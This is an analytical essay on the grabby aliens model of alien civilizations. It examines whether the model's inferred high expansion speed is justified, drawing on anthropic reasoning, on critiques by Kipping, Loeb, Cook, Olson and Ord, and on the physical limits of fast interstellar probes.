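# The expansion-speed objection to the grabby aliens model

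## The grabby aliens model and how it estimates speed

The grabby aliens model is a statistical account of where alien civilizations are and why nobody on Earth has seen one. In the model, some civilizations already fill much of the universe, and they spread so fast that their light arrives only shortly before they do. Critics object that this speed is a convenient assumption. The astronomer David Kipping calls it "a kind of Get Out of Jail Free card", a remark the economist Robin Hanson quotes and answers in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* (2024). In the same piece, Hanson replies to the astrophysicist Avi Loeb, who finds such speeds physically unrealistic, that the speed is inferred from data.

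The model comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson. A grabby civilization (the paper also uses the word "loud") keeps expanding, visibly changes the space it controls, and prevents others like us from arising there. It keeps its territory unless another grabby civilization displaces it. A quiet civilization does not expand, does not last, or does not visibly change its surroundings. Hanson and his coauthors argue that a rare few grabby civilizations could have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe, whatever the rest chose to do, and they do not assume that most civilizations turn grabby.

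All grabby civilizations in the model expand at one speed, v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, c. This is the net speed of the frontier, including stops. The ship speed, which is the cruising speed of a single probe, must be at least as high, but the gap may be small. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), the physicist S. Jay Olson, who modelled such civilizations before Hanson did, pictured probes that spend a thousand to ten thousand years settling and copying themselves at each galaxy and then coast for millions of years to the next. In *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018), Olson justified using a single speed by arguing that the difficulty of going faster must rise steeply somewhere below c, so mature civilizations should all reach roughly the same practical limit.

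The model has three free parameters, and one observation fixes each. The chance of a new civilization grows as a power of time, and the history of life on Earth gives that power. Humanity's arrival 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang gives the appearance rate, the number of grabby civilizations that arise per unit of volume and time. The fact that we see nothing alien-looking in the sky gives the expansion speed.

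### Hard steps and the deadline

The power law goes back to a 1983 proposal by the physicist Brandon Carter. Suppose evolution has to pass through several hard steps, each so unlikely that its expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one such step by time T is proportional to T, and the chance of completing n of them in sequence is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of completing them all. Cancer researchers use the same law because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

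The model lets us estimate n from the timing of life on Earth. On planets where every hard step succeeds within the habitable window T, each step takes T/(n+1) on average, however hard it was, and the time left over at the end has the same average length. Hanson and colleagues put Earth's habitable window at about 5.4 billion years. Complex life has roughly 1.1 billion years left, which fits 3.9 steps. The first life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which fits 12.5. They use 6 as a middle value for n and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. This wide range seems right, since the two durations differ by about a factor of three.

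A high power makes humanity look strangely early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times longer, and a law like T⁶ puts most of the probability on planets around those stars. Combining the law with rates of star formation and stellar lifetimes predicts that more than 99 percent of advanced life will arrive after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if planets stay habitable for at most 10 billion years, about the Sun's lifetime, six hard steps would put humanity within the first 10.6 percent of advanced life to arrive.

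That calculation assumes that one civilization's arrival makes no difference to the next. Without that assumption, the puzzle goes away. If grabby civilizations will soon take all the space, no latecomer can arise on the long-lived planets, and any civilization that sees an empty sky must arise before the space is taken. In his January 2021 account of the idea, *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Aaronson describes a universe that expanding spheres will probably dominate hundreds of billions of years from now, when a newcomer like humanity would no longer have a chance.

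Biologists and astronomers dispute the hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were none, and according to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), such criticism has reduced the grabby model's impact. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) defends the hard-steps model, partly by arguing that rare intelligence is the simplest explanation for why we see none elsewhere. Kipping prefers to assume that planets around small red stars cannot host creatures like us, which would exclude most long-lived planets and so remove much of our apparent earliness.

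Estimating the appearance rate requires a bolder assumption, because it uses humanity's date as evidence about grabby civilizations, though humanity is not one. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that nothing marks our place and time as unusual among grabby origins. Today's date is then close to a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. They compare this to standing on a strange planet and judging, from the way things bounce, that one could jump 1.3 metres. One could then conclude, without jumping, that the gravity is like that of Mars. The method gives the rate to within about a factor of two.

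The model also implies that a third to a half of the universe already lies inside grabby territory at the average grabby origin date. Awkwardly, an observer at a random place at that date would then expect to see some of that territory.

### Why a fast frontier leaves the sky empty

A diagram with space running from left to right and time running upward shows where grabby civilizations could have started. Earth today is a point near the top. Two lines sloping down and away from it at the speed of light enclose Earth's past light cone, which is all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. A narrower cone inside it has the same tip, and the expansion speed v sets the slope of its sides. A grabby civilization that began anywhere in the inner cone would have reached Earth by now, and there would be no young civilization here to observe a sky without aliens. None began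 there, so any grabby civilization visible from Earth must have started in the gap between the two cones.

Hanson drew this diagram in *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens* (2021), and the estimate of speed depends on it. As the expansion speed v rises, the inner cone widens and the gap between it and the light cone shrinks. When v is close to c, there is almost nowhere a civilization could have begun early enough for its light to have reached us but too late for its probes to have arrived. This is a selection effect, a bias in what we observe because some situations would leave no observers like us.

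Olson turned the picture into a formula. At any past moment the inner cone takes up a fraction v³ of the volume of the outer one, which leaves 1 − v³ for the gap. Let A be the average number of grabby origins in the whole light cone if they occur at random. The chance that the inner cone contains none is then e^(−Av³), and this is also the fraction of the universe that is still unfilled, 1 − h, where h is the filled fraction. The chance that the gap contains at least one is 1 − e^(−A(1−v³)). Eliminating A gives

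P(at least one visible) = 1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1).

The formula no longer includes the appearance rate or relies on any theory of how life evolves. It depends only on the speed and the fullness of the universe. The table shows the results when h is 40 percent, about the average in Hanson's simulations, and when h is 3.4 percent, which matches one of Olson's earlier scenarios.

| Expansion speed | Share of the past light cone left as gap | Chance of seeing at least one, 40% full | Chance of seeing at least one, 3.4% full |
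|---|---|---|---|
| c/3 | 96% | over 99.99% | 59% |
| c/2 | 88% | 97% | 22% |
| 3c/4 | 58% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.9c | 27% | 17% | 1% |

Any grabby civilizations in view would probably look large enough to notice. A civilization looks small only if it began just before the last moment at which its light could still have reached Earth, and most possible starting times are earlier than that. Olson calculated the apparent size of the nearest visible domain for expansion speeds from 0.1c to 0.9c. In every case where any should be visible, the median was within a factor of ten of one percent of the whole sky, which is about the area of two thousand full Moons.

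Hanson and colleagues made their own estimate by simulation. They placed a hundred million candidate origins at random in a box of space, drew their times from the power law, and removed every candidate that an earlier civilization would already have reached. Those that remained were the grabby civilizations. The frontier moved at the same speed in every run. To represent a slower frontier, they raised the speed of light relative to it and counted again how many civilizations could see another when they began.

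The grabby aliens paper states its speed result in three ways that do not quite match. It calls speeds below about c/3 "greatly disfavored", especially when n is high, because an empty sky would then be very unlikely. Its overview says v must be within about 25 percent of lightspeed for a civilization to be more likely to see no others than to see some. Olson's formula gives a similar break-even point, between 0.72c and 0.79c for a universe between a third and a half full. The paper's conclusion puts the estimate at "over half of lightspeed", which lies between the other two figures and looks more like a summary than a separate calculation. At 0.6c, an empty sky like Earth's would be less likely than not, but not extremely unlikely.

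The paper's table of specific numbers shows that the case against intermediate speeds is weak. With v at c/2 and a power of 6, the largest visible alien territory is already above zero at the 25th percentile, so more than three quarters of civilizations see another one when they begin, and fewer than a quarter see none, as we do. (The 25th-percentile angle is 0.132, presumably in radians, which would be about fifteen Moons across.) With v at 3c/4 and a power of 12, the 25th percentile is zero and the 75th is not, so between a quarter and three quarters see another. The comparison does not isolate the effect of speed, because the two cases also differ in power. The table does correct a rule of thumb from Hanson's earlier blog post, that the chance of seeing nothing is roughly v/c, which would give a half at c/2 instead of less than a quarter.

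The proposed method for updating on the evidence also has a small problem. It measures support for a given speed by dividing the number of civilizations that see nothing by the number that see something, then multiplies prior probabilities by this ratio. Bayes' rule calls for the fraction of civilizations that see nothing, which can never exceed one, whereas the ratio grows without limit as v approaches c. The two are nearly equal for slow speeds, so the case against c/3 stands, but the ratio exaggerates differences in support among fast speeds. In a universe 40 percent full, an empty sky should favour 0.9c over 3c/4 by a factor of about 1.7, but the ratio gives a factor of nearly 5.

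How full the universe is matters at least as much as these other factors, as Olson's earlier work shows. In *Hail S. Jay Olson* (2021), Hanson acknowledged that Olson had published a series of papers over the previous five years estimating the appearance rate and speed from nearly the same data, and that he and his co-authors had developed their model without knowing of those papers. Their model added the hard-steps power law and the argument from earliness. Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) works through 81 scenarios that differ in speed, the history of habitable planets, and how late humanity is among comparable civilizations. If humanity arrived at the average time, the simplest of these histories gives 35 visible civilizations at 0.1c, 1.2 at 0.3c, 0.24 at 0.5c and 0.013 at 0.9c. If humanity is one standard deviation late, the figures are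 450, 16, 3.2 and 0.17.

By the formula above, the first set of numbers corresponds to a universe 3.4 percent full and the second to one about 36 percent full. The second is close to Hanson's figure, and at that level an empty sky is evidence of fast expansion in both models. In the emptier universe it is only weak evidence, because even at c/3 a civilization would see nothing about two times in five. The estimate of speed therefore depends on the case for a crowded universe, which depends on human earliness, which in turn depends on the hard steps. A reader persuaded by Mills and colleagues has less reason to think v is high, though their argument does not affect Olson's geometry. In the later paper *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord treated v as uncertain and used the self-indication assumption, which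 favours hypotheses with more observers in our situation.

Hanson and colleagues add that if grabby civilizations change their territory only subtly, astronomers may have overlooked it, in which case the lack of sightings puts no limit on v. They predict that the borders of these territories would then appear as long circular arcs across the sky, which a search might find.

### Which results depend on the speed

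The deadline explanation of human earliness does not require aliens to expand quickly. Halving the expansion speed in the model also halves the average distance between civilizations, but it does not change the order or relative timing of their origins, or the fraction of space filled at each origin date. This is because the appearance rate is fitted. A slower frontier takes longer to fill a given volume, so the rate has to be higher for the universe to fill on the same schedule. In Olson's tables, the required rate likewise falls by a factor of about 730, or nine cubed, as the expansion speed rises from 0.1c to 0.9c.

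If Kipping's charge of convenience were entirely right and the high speed had to be given up, the model would still explain why humanity is early. But it would no longer explain why the sky looks empty, because we would see slow civilizations that already held a third or more of the universe.

The number of galaxies each civilization ends up with grows as the cube of its expansion speed, v, so a civilization that expands ten times more slowly ends up with a thousandth as many. The paper's headline range is 100,000 to 30 million galaxies per civilization, and its graph of these numbers assumes expansion at lightspeed. At c/2, every figure on that graph would be an eighth as large.

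The model's dates in years also depend on v. The paper converts the simulation's time units to years by matching today's 13.8 billion years to the origin date of a simulated civilization. It uses only civilizations that see no others for this step, since humanity sees none, although its graphs then include all civilizations. When expansion is slow, the civilizations that see no others are mostly the earliest, so humanity is placed early in the order and the other civilizations' dates move later. In the paper's example with v at c/2 and a power of 6, the middle half of grabby civilizations begin between 15.2 and 21.2 billion years after the Big Bang, which puts humanity in the first quarter. At 3c/4 and a power of 12, the range is 13.5 to 16.0 billion years, though the higher power accounts for some of the difference. The forecast that humanity's descendants could meet aliens in 200 million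 to 2 billion years uses the same conversion, so it also depends somewhat on v.

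## Whether an empty sky is evidence of fast expansion

In a 2024 video that Hanson quotes in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Kipping objects that no experiment could "falsify this hypothesis" of fast expansion, even in principle. If grabby civilizations travel at nearly the speed of light, we should expect to see none of them, so an empty sky is what the model predicts. Hanson replies that nobody can directly test any claim about alien speeds until we see aliens, and that a sighting would then confirm a fast speed as easily as a slow one. Long before any sighting, humanity will learn how fast it can travel, first from engineering studies and then from its own ships.

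The engineering reply is the better of the two, because the fast-expansion hypothesis is falsifiable in principle, but probably not with a telescope. A sighting could refute it, since astronomers could work out a civilization's speed from the visible shape of its territory. But if expansion is fast, hardly anyone ever sees another civilization, and surveys will keep finding nothing whether or not Kipping is right. An engineering limit would be much harder to reconcile with the model. If no ship could exceed 0.1c, then in a universe half full of civilizations expanding at that speed, about 690 of them should be visible from a typical unoccupied place. The model could then survive only if we had somehow overlooked them all.

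Hanson's other reply is that the speed is an inference, not an assumption. This is true, but it answers less of the objection than it seems to. The same method would have given a low speed if we had seen large alien territories. Because the empty sky was used to infer the speed, it cannot also count as a successful prediction of the model. The inference also assumes that grabby civilizations exist. Hanson and colleagues state this condition in their overview, where they conclude that grabby aliens, "if they exist, expand very fast". In their abstract, they omit it and estimate that such civilizations now control 40 to 50 percent of the universe.

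### "If they exist, they are fast"

A reader of Hanson's blog pressed this point in 2021. Hanson had just told the reader that the model predicts we would see aliens if they expanded much more slowly. The reader replied that an empty sky should also make us more confident that aliens are absent or never turn grabby, not just that they are fast. Hanson's statement is correct, but it only compares fast grabby aliens with slow ones and doesn't address whether grabby aliens exist.

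Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, give the formulas needed to see how much the objection matters. They write the average number of grabby origins in our past light cone as aS, where a is the appearance rate and S is a constant. The chance that nobody has overrun us is then e^(−av³S), and the expected number visible is a(1 − v³)S. In a universe half full of grabby civilizations, the chance of seeing none comes to 0.8 percent at 0.5c, 39 percent at 0.75c and 77 percent at 0.9c. (This is a simplified calculation, not the simulation that Hanson and colleagues ran.)

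We can give each of three hypotheses a probability of one third: no grabby civilizations are near enough to matter, grabby civilizations fill half of space and expand at 0.9c, or they fill half of space and expand at 0.5c.

| Hypothesis | Before looking | After seeing nothing, with our survival taken as given | After seeing nothing, with our survival counted as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grabby civilizations | 33% | 56% | 72% |
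| Half full, 0.9c | 33% | 43% | 28% |
| Half full, 0.5c | 33% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

An empty sky moves the odds between the two alien hypotheses from even to about 99 to 1 in favour of the fast one. It is therefore strong evidence that aliens are fast if they exist. But the probability that they exist and are fast rises only from 33 to 43 percent, and the probability that there are no aliens rises more. The last column also includes the fact that nobody has overrun Earth, which had only an even chance under either alien hypothesis. Including it brings the probability of fast aliens below its initial 33 percent.

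An empty sky favors fast-expanding aliens over slow ones, but it doesn't favor fast-expanding aliens over no aliens at all. To argue that these aliens exist, Hanson and colleagues have to rely on how early humans appeared in the history of the universe.

### How much of the inference comes from the sky

The case for high speed also needs more than the sky when the rivals are all aliens. Suppose we hold the appearance rate fixed and ask for the chance that we are both here and looking at an empty sky. That means multiplying the chance that nobody has overrun us by the chance that nobody is visible:

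e^(−av³S) × e^(−a(1−v³)S) = e^(−aS).

The probability that we exist and see an empty sky does not depend on the expansion speed. Both conditions hold only if no grabby civilization originated in our past light cone, and the speed affects only which origins there would have prevented us from existing and which would have been visible. Suppose there are two origins in our past light cone on average. At 0.5c, the probability that no grabby civilization has reached Earth is 78 percent, and if none has, the probability that we see none is 17 percent. At 0.9c, these probabilities are 23 and 58 percent. The probability of both is 13.5 percent at either speed.

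Two further steps turn this into an argument for fast expansion. The first is to take our survival as given, on the grounds that nobody could observe the alternative. The second is to set the rate at which civilizations appear from the date humanity appeared, so that slower expansion means more civilizations.

Most of the argument's strength comes from the second step. If the rate is set so that the universe is half full at 0.9c, and the same rate is used for 0.5c, the chance of seeing nothing, given that we have survived, is 77 percent at 0.9c and 44 percent at 0.5c. This favours the fast case by less than 2 to 1. If the rate for the slow case is instead raised almost sixfold, so that the universe is half full in that case too, the ratio becomes 99 to 1. An empty sky is therefore only weak evidence about speed on its own, but it becomes strong evidence if we have some other reason to think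 that the universe is crowded.

### What changes if we count observers

Olson and Ord disagree with Hanson and colleagues about whether anthropic reasoning should take our survival as given. Olson and Ord use the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which a hypothesis gains support from each civilization at humanity's stage that it predicts in unoccupied space today. The number of such civilizations is proportional to the rate at which they arise multiplied by the fraction of space that is still unoccupied.

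Olson and Ord assume almost total ignorance of that rate and spread their prior evenly over its orders of magnitude. For any prior over speed, P(v), averaging over all the rates then gives a posterior proportional to P(v)/v³. Slower expansion becomes more probable because it leaves more room for civilizations like ours to arise. Someone who began with even odds on 0.1c and 0.9c should become 99.9 percent confident of 0.1c, since the slow universe contains 729 times as many such civilizations.

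That is before anyone looks at the sky. A search that would catch a fraction f of the visible civilizations, and finds none, changes the result to P(v)/(v³ + f(1 − v³)). Starting from the same even odds:

| Share of visible civilizations the search would catch | Confidence in 0.1c after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

For someone who accepts the SIA, even a perfect search that finds nothing only restores the prior, because the chance of being here and seeing nothing does not depend on v, as the previous calculation showed. The empty sky is strong evidence for fast expansion, but it only cancels the equally strong evidence for slow expansion that came from our existence.

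Olson and Ord predict that if the SIA is sound and current surveys would miss most expanding civilizations, the highest practical spacecraft speed should turn out to be surprisingly low. They treat this prediction as testable. Hanson and colleagues' reasoning implies a speed above half that of light. The two forecasts conflict despite being based on much the same facts about the sky, so it is hard to say that the data alone imply a high speed. Olson and Ord grant that there are reasons to doubt the SIA, as there are to doubt every rival rule.

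Kipping has since used the same kind of reasoning in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (June 2026), which models self-spreading "infections" that make galaxies unable to produce observers like us. The model's three inputs are how often infections start, how fast they spread, and the earliest date at which one can start. Kipping does not assume that infected regions look different, so he does not use the empty sky to set the speed. Instead, he tries 0.1c and speeds close to c.

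For a fixed speed, Kipping finds that the number of observers like us is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where λ is the rate at which infections start and k measures how much space each one fills. This number is greatest when infections have filled 63 percent of the universe. Letting the speed vary as well gives the same result as Olson and Ord's. The maximum number of observers is proportional to 1/k, and k grows roughly as the cube of the speed, so there can be far more observers like us if infections spread slowly.

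### A replication with speed left open

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) covers the whole dispute with one Bayesian model. It assigns priors to eight quantities, including the number of hard steps, the longest time a planet stays habitable, and the expansion speed, whose prior has a median of 0.5c and a minimum of 0.01c. It then updates on when humanity appeared and on the empty sky, under several anthropic rules.

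Under the SIA, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1 percent. The main rival rule is the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist in some reference class. Cook argues that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use this rule, with observers in civilizations that have not turned grabby as the reference class. But when he applies it himself, the probability that we are alone is 64, 85 or 92 percent, depending on how hard he assumes it is for life to develop. He therefore fails to reproduce their conclusion that grabby aliens exist.

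Cook also ran each update on the weaker observation that we are not inside grabby territory, which allows for distant territory that we have overlooked. In one variant of his priors, the probability that we are alone is 40 percent given the weaker observation and 59 percent if the sky really is empty. Hanson's reader described this effect.

The expansion speed v that the model implies depends on the reference class. If the class also includes observers inside grabby civilizations, the self-sampling assumption favors the lowest possible v, because faster expansion creates more observers unlike us. In a later exchange, Cook noted that if the class contains only civilizations that see no grabby ones, the deadline explanation of earliness also requires high speeds. I find no argument in the exchange that settles which class is correct.

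Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022) that Cook's priors predetermined the result. He objected that they exclude slow expansion, but this seems mistaken, since the prior Cook describes assigns about a third of its probability to speeds below c/3 and about 9 percent to speeds below 0.1c. Hanson's objection about planet lifetimes is stronger. Cook's main prior for the longest habitable lifetime has a median of around 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the actual median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion. Ruling out most long-lived planets also removes most of the earliness that the grabby aliens model is meant to explain.

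Cook had tried a wider prior, with a median of 500 billion years, and still put about 60 percent of the probability on universes with less than one grabby civilization per observable volume. He also answered that a deadline explains less than Hanson thinks. Suppose planets became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations fill everything by 20 billion. A long-lived planet then has 15 billion years to produce intelligence, three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, it is 729 times as likely to succeed, so our being on a short-lived planet still looks odd. Cook does accept that anyone certain that the long-lived planets around small red stars can support advanced life should expect grabby aliens under the self-sampling assumption too.

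### Other explanations for the empty sky

The simplest alternative is that grabby civilizations are rare. Kipping's preferred explanation in 2024 was that aggressive expansion "just doesn't happen for some reason". Hanson objects that if intelligence is common among the roughly 10²⁴ stars of the observable universe, the chance of turning grabby would have to be absurdly small. He finds it easier to believe that life rarely gets past some early step that allows only one attempt.

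Kipping's later paper calculates that infections spreading at 0.1c fill half of the universe by today if about one galaxy in a million has produced one, assuming they can start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Near lightspeed, one galaxy in a billion, or one star in 10²⁰, is enough. This second figure also applies to visibility, because an infection that spreads at lightspeed arrives together with its own light. At one origin per billion galaxies, about half of all places have no origin in their past light cone, whatever the expansion speed. If expansion is always visible, an empty sky therefore suggests that it starts in about one galaxy in a billion or fewer.

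Such extreme rarity is plausible because we know so little about how often civilizations appear. Before considering the evidence, Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude from 10¹⁰ down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ civilizations per cubic billion light years per billion years as equally plausible. Nearly nine tenths of those orders of magnitude lie below the rate at which we would expect to see or meet anyone, even if every civilization went on to expand. So unless we accept the SIA or the argument from earliness, rarity needs no special explanation.

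The aliens may also be there without our having noticed them, which would leave their expansion speed unconstrained. In *Are Expansive Aliens Obvious?*, Hanson points out that the rest of the model would still hold, as long as we would at least notice being inside grabby territory.

A civilization could go further and leave its territory looking untouched, letting new life arise there but preventing any serious rival from emerging. It might do this to hide from other civilizations, to avoid conflict among its own settlements, or to study newcomers like us. It would count as quiet by Hanson and colleagues' definition, however far it spread. A single faction could start a visible expansion, although a powerful majority might be able to stop it, and the first civilization in a region could impose its policy on later ones.

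The SIA favours quiet expansion over the grabby picture because it leaves room for many more observers like us. I would still give it less weight than rarity, because it needs a policy that holds across enormous distances for billions of years. It also doesn't explain why humans appeared so early, unless the quiet civilizations eventually stop new life from arising. But if it is true, the empty sky sets no limit on expansion speed, and the expansion could already have reached us.

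According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), the lack of detections in existing surveys suggests that civilizations visibly using whole galaxies are rare or absent, but it does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. On that view, the grabby model mainly limits the number of expanding civilizations, not their visibility.

The surveys are also limited as tests of visible expansion. Cook relies on an infrared search published by Griffith and colleagues in 2015. It looked for waste heat from civilizations that capture their galaxy's starlight. Among about 100,000 galaxies, it found none with a civilization using more than 85 percent of the light, but this doesn't rule out civilizations that use half. The sample contains only as many galaxies as the smallest territory in Hanson and colleagues' range, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review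 of the field, puts the typical distance to such territories at around a billion light years.

Olson and Ord leave open what fraction of expanding civilizations the existing data would have revealed. For anyone who accepts the SIA, the conclusion about speed depends heavily on that fraction. If it is one in ten, the person who began with even odds should still be 88 percent confident that the practical limit is nearer 0.1c than 0.9c.

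## Whether probes could travel fast enough

In August 2024 Loeb published an essay objecting that travel near the speed of light needs "an unrealistic energy supply" and "unrealistic shielding". Hanson quotes these objections in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* and replies that the probes' builders would be millions to billions of years more advanced than us, and that "we already seem to have promising designs for 0.15c speeds".

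The 0.15c designs do little to support the model, which requires expansion at more than half the speed of light. In a universe half full of civilizations expanding at 0.15c, about 200 of them should be visible. Faster probes also need much more energy. A kilogram has 13.5 times as much kinetic energy at 0.5c as at 0.15c, and 58 times as much at 0.8c. Any answer to Loeb therefore has to rest on what far more advanced builders could do, which means separating the limits set by known physics from those of present engineering.

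### What exists now

The best-known project for a fast probe is Breakthrough Starshot, which began in 2016 and aimed to send gram-scale craft past Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, at 0.2c. A laser array on the ground would push each craft by shining on a reflective sail, so the craft would need no fuel. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that the funding has stopped and quotes an email in which the project's director, Pete Worden, describes the project as on hold. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success Part I*, objects that Starshot only paused in 2024, after a first phase that met its goal of identifying possible fatal obstacles and checking whether credible solutions exist. The two accounts are compatible, because the study phase ended and nobody is paying to build the system. Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part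 II)* (2026) points out that researchers have continued to publish.

Among recent designs, *Project Setu* (2026) describes a 100-gigawatt laser array that, by calculation, would bring a 2-gram probe to 0.2c over about 7 million kilometres. Experiments are at a much earlier stage. In *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (2026), researchers used a laser to move a very thin sail in the laboratory. They then calculated that a 45-centimetre version carrying a 1-gram payload would reach about 90 kilometres per second, or 0.03 percent of lightspeed, after five minutes under the same intensity of light. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025), a review, places laser sails at the concept and early experiment stage.

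Starshot's probes would also fly past their target, but a grabby civilization needs probes that stop and build something. Researchers have only calculated how such probes might perform, and most of these calculations assume machines that nobody has built.

### Dust and gas

Small dust grains between the stars wear a probe down, and rare large ones could destroy it. A grain weighing one microgram, about a tenth of a millimetre across, hits a probe moving at 0.5c with 14 megajoules, the energy of about 3 kilograms of TNT. At 0.99c it hits with 550 megajoules, or about 130 kilograms of TNT. The impact energy is (γ − 1)mc², where m is the grain's mass, γ is 1/√(1 − u²/c²) and u is the probe's speed. Typical grains are less than a thousandth as wide and weigh about a billion times less, so at 0.5c each one delivers about a hundredth of a joule.

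Hoang, Lazarian, Loeb and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated the wear on a Starshot probe at 0.2c. Dust would erode about half a millimetre of its surface, and heavy atoms in the gas would damage quartz to a depth of about a tenth of a millimetre. They fitted the size of the damage to laboratory measurements of fast ions in quartz and graphite, so this part has some experimental support. The damage tracks get smaller as the probe speeds up, because a faster atom leaves less energy in each layer it passes through. At 0.05c, oxygen is heavy enough to leave a track in quartz, but at 0.4c only atoms about as heavy as iron do. The paper also suggests ways to shield the probe.

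*Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (Long 2023) gives erosion rates of 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ grams per second for the same mission, or about 6 milligrams to 6 grams over a twenty-year flight. For a probe weighing a few grams, the loss would be harmless at the lowest rate but would consume the entire spacecraft at the highest.

The most specific claim of a speed limit comes from Edelstein and Edelstein (2012), who argue in *Speed kills* that a fast ship turns the thin hydrogen between the stars into radiation that would kill passengers and destroy electronics unless the ship stays below about 0.5c. When a reader raised this limit on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2021, Hanson answered that what matters is what our descendants could do in ten million years, which is hard to know.

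He could have given a stronger answer, because the limit assumes the ship cannot shield itself. Centauri Dreams' *Shielding the Starship* (2009) summarizes calculations by Semyonov in which a titanium or aluminium hull gives enough protection up to about 0.3c, while 0.8c requires several metres of titanium or a barrier of water. Such a shield would be hugely heavy on a crewed ship, but it only has to be as wide as the probe behind it. Five metres of titanium with a cross-section of one square centimetre weighs about 2 kilograms.

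The Edelsteins also assume 1.8 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre, a figure for space inside a galaxy. The universe as a whole averages about one atom per four cubic metres. At that average density, a probe crossing 3.26 million light years between galaxies would meet fewer atoms than it would in one light year at the Edelsteins' density. Hydrogen may well slow travel within galaxies, but it doesn't seem to limit travel between them.

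Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out limits from both heat and dust. At 0.87c, gas inside a galaxy would heat the front of a probe with 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than thirty times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A one-metre cube would still not reach the melting point of iron until it passed 0.996c. For dust, Sandberg asks when a collision would carry enough energy to break every chemical bond in the probe. This gives

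γ_max = 1 + km/(m_d c²),

where m is the probe's mass, m_d is the grain's mass, and k is 66 megajoules per kilogram, the value for diamond. With a grain of 2.5 micrograms, which he treats as a plausible common hazard, the limit is about 0.63c for a 1-kilogram probe and 0.91c for a 5-kilogram one. If a tenth of that energy is enough to wreck the probe, the limits fall to 0.24c and 0.49c.

Heavier probes can go faster under this formula, and dust barely limits the speed of a probe of several tonnes. The formula is probably too generous, since Sandberg notes that a real impact would concentrate its damage in a cone instead of spreading it through the whole probe. The size of the grain is also uncertain. Under the standard theories, grains this large are too rare to matter, but he cites newer results suggesting that they are more common.

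Drag from the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang matters much less. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, show that this drag limits travel but becomes serious only when γ is around 10⁸. Thompson (2015), in *Near-light speed travel increasingly impossible, according to maths*, gives the threshold as 99.9999999999999967 percent of lightspeed.

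### Stopping at the other end

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the most detailed plan for probes at the speeds the model needs. They wanted to show that a civilization could reach other galaxies using known physics. Their payload is a 30-gram self-replicating probe, including its AI and manipulator arms. They chose that mass partly by comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a tree. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

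A launcher at home would supply the speed, so the probe would carry fuel only for stopping. The amount follows from the relativistic rocket equation,

Δu = c · tanh[(w/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)],

where Δu is the speed to lose, w is the effective exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ is the mass that arrives. Because the mass ratio sits inside a logarithm, each further gain in speed multiplies the fuel. The table gives the masses that Armstrong and Sandberg settled on. Its last two columns show how long a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would have to run to launch probes at every galaxy within reach.

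| Engine for stopping | Launch speed | Launch mass, 30 g payload | Probes per galaxy | Time to power all launches, 30 g payload | Same, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 0.99c | 1 kg | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

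The masses depend heavily on the engine's performance, which Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge is a weak point. If the fission engine were half as efficient as they assume, the launch mass would be about 300 times larger, at nearly 10,000 tonnes. The masses could also be lower than they estimate. In his 2018 report, Sandberg gives fusion an exhaust speed of 0.119c instead of 0.084c, which would reduce the mass needed at 0.8c from 13.6 tonnes to about 300 kilograms.

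A bigger problem is the engine's weight. In the calculation, the rocket consumes its own structure as propellant until only the 30-gram payload is left, but nobody knows how to build a fusion reactor that works when it weighs a few grams. If the smallest workable engine weighs a tonne, the probe has to bring a tonne nearly to rest, and the launch mass grows in proportion. The 500-tonne column covers a far heavier machine, and its times are still short by cosmic standards.

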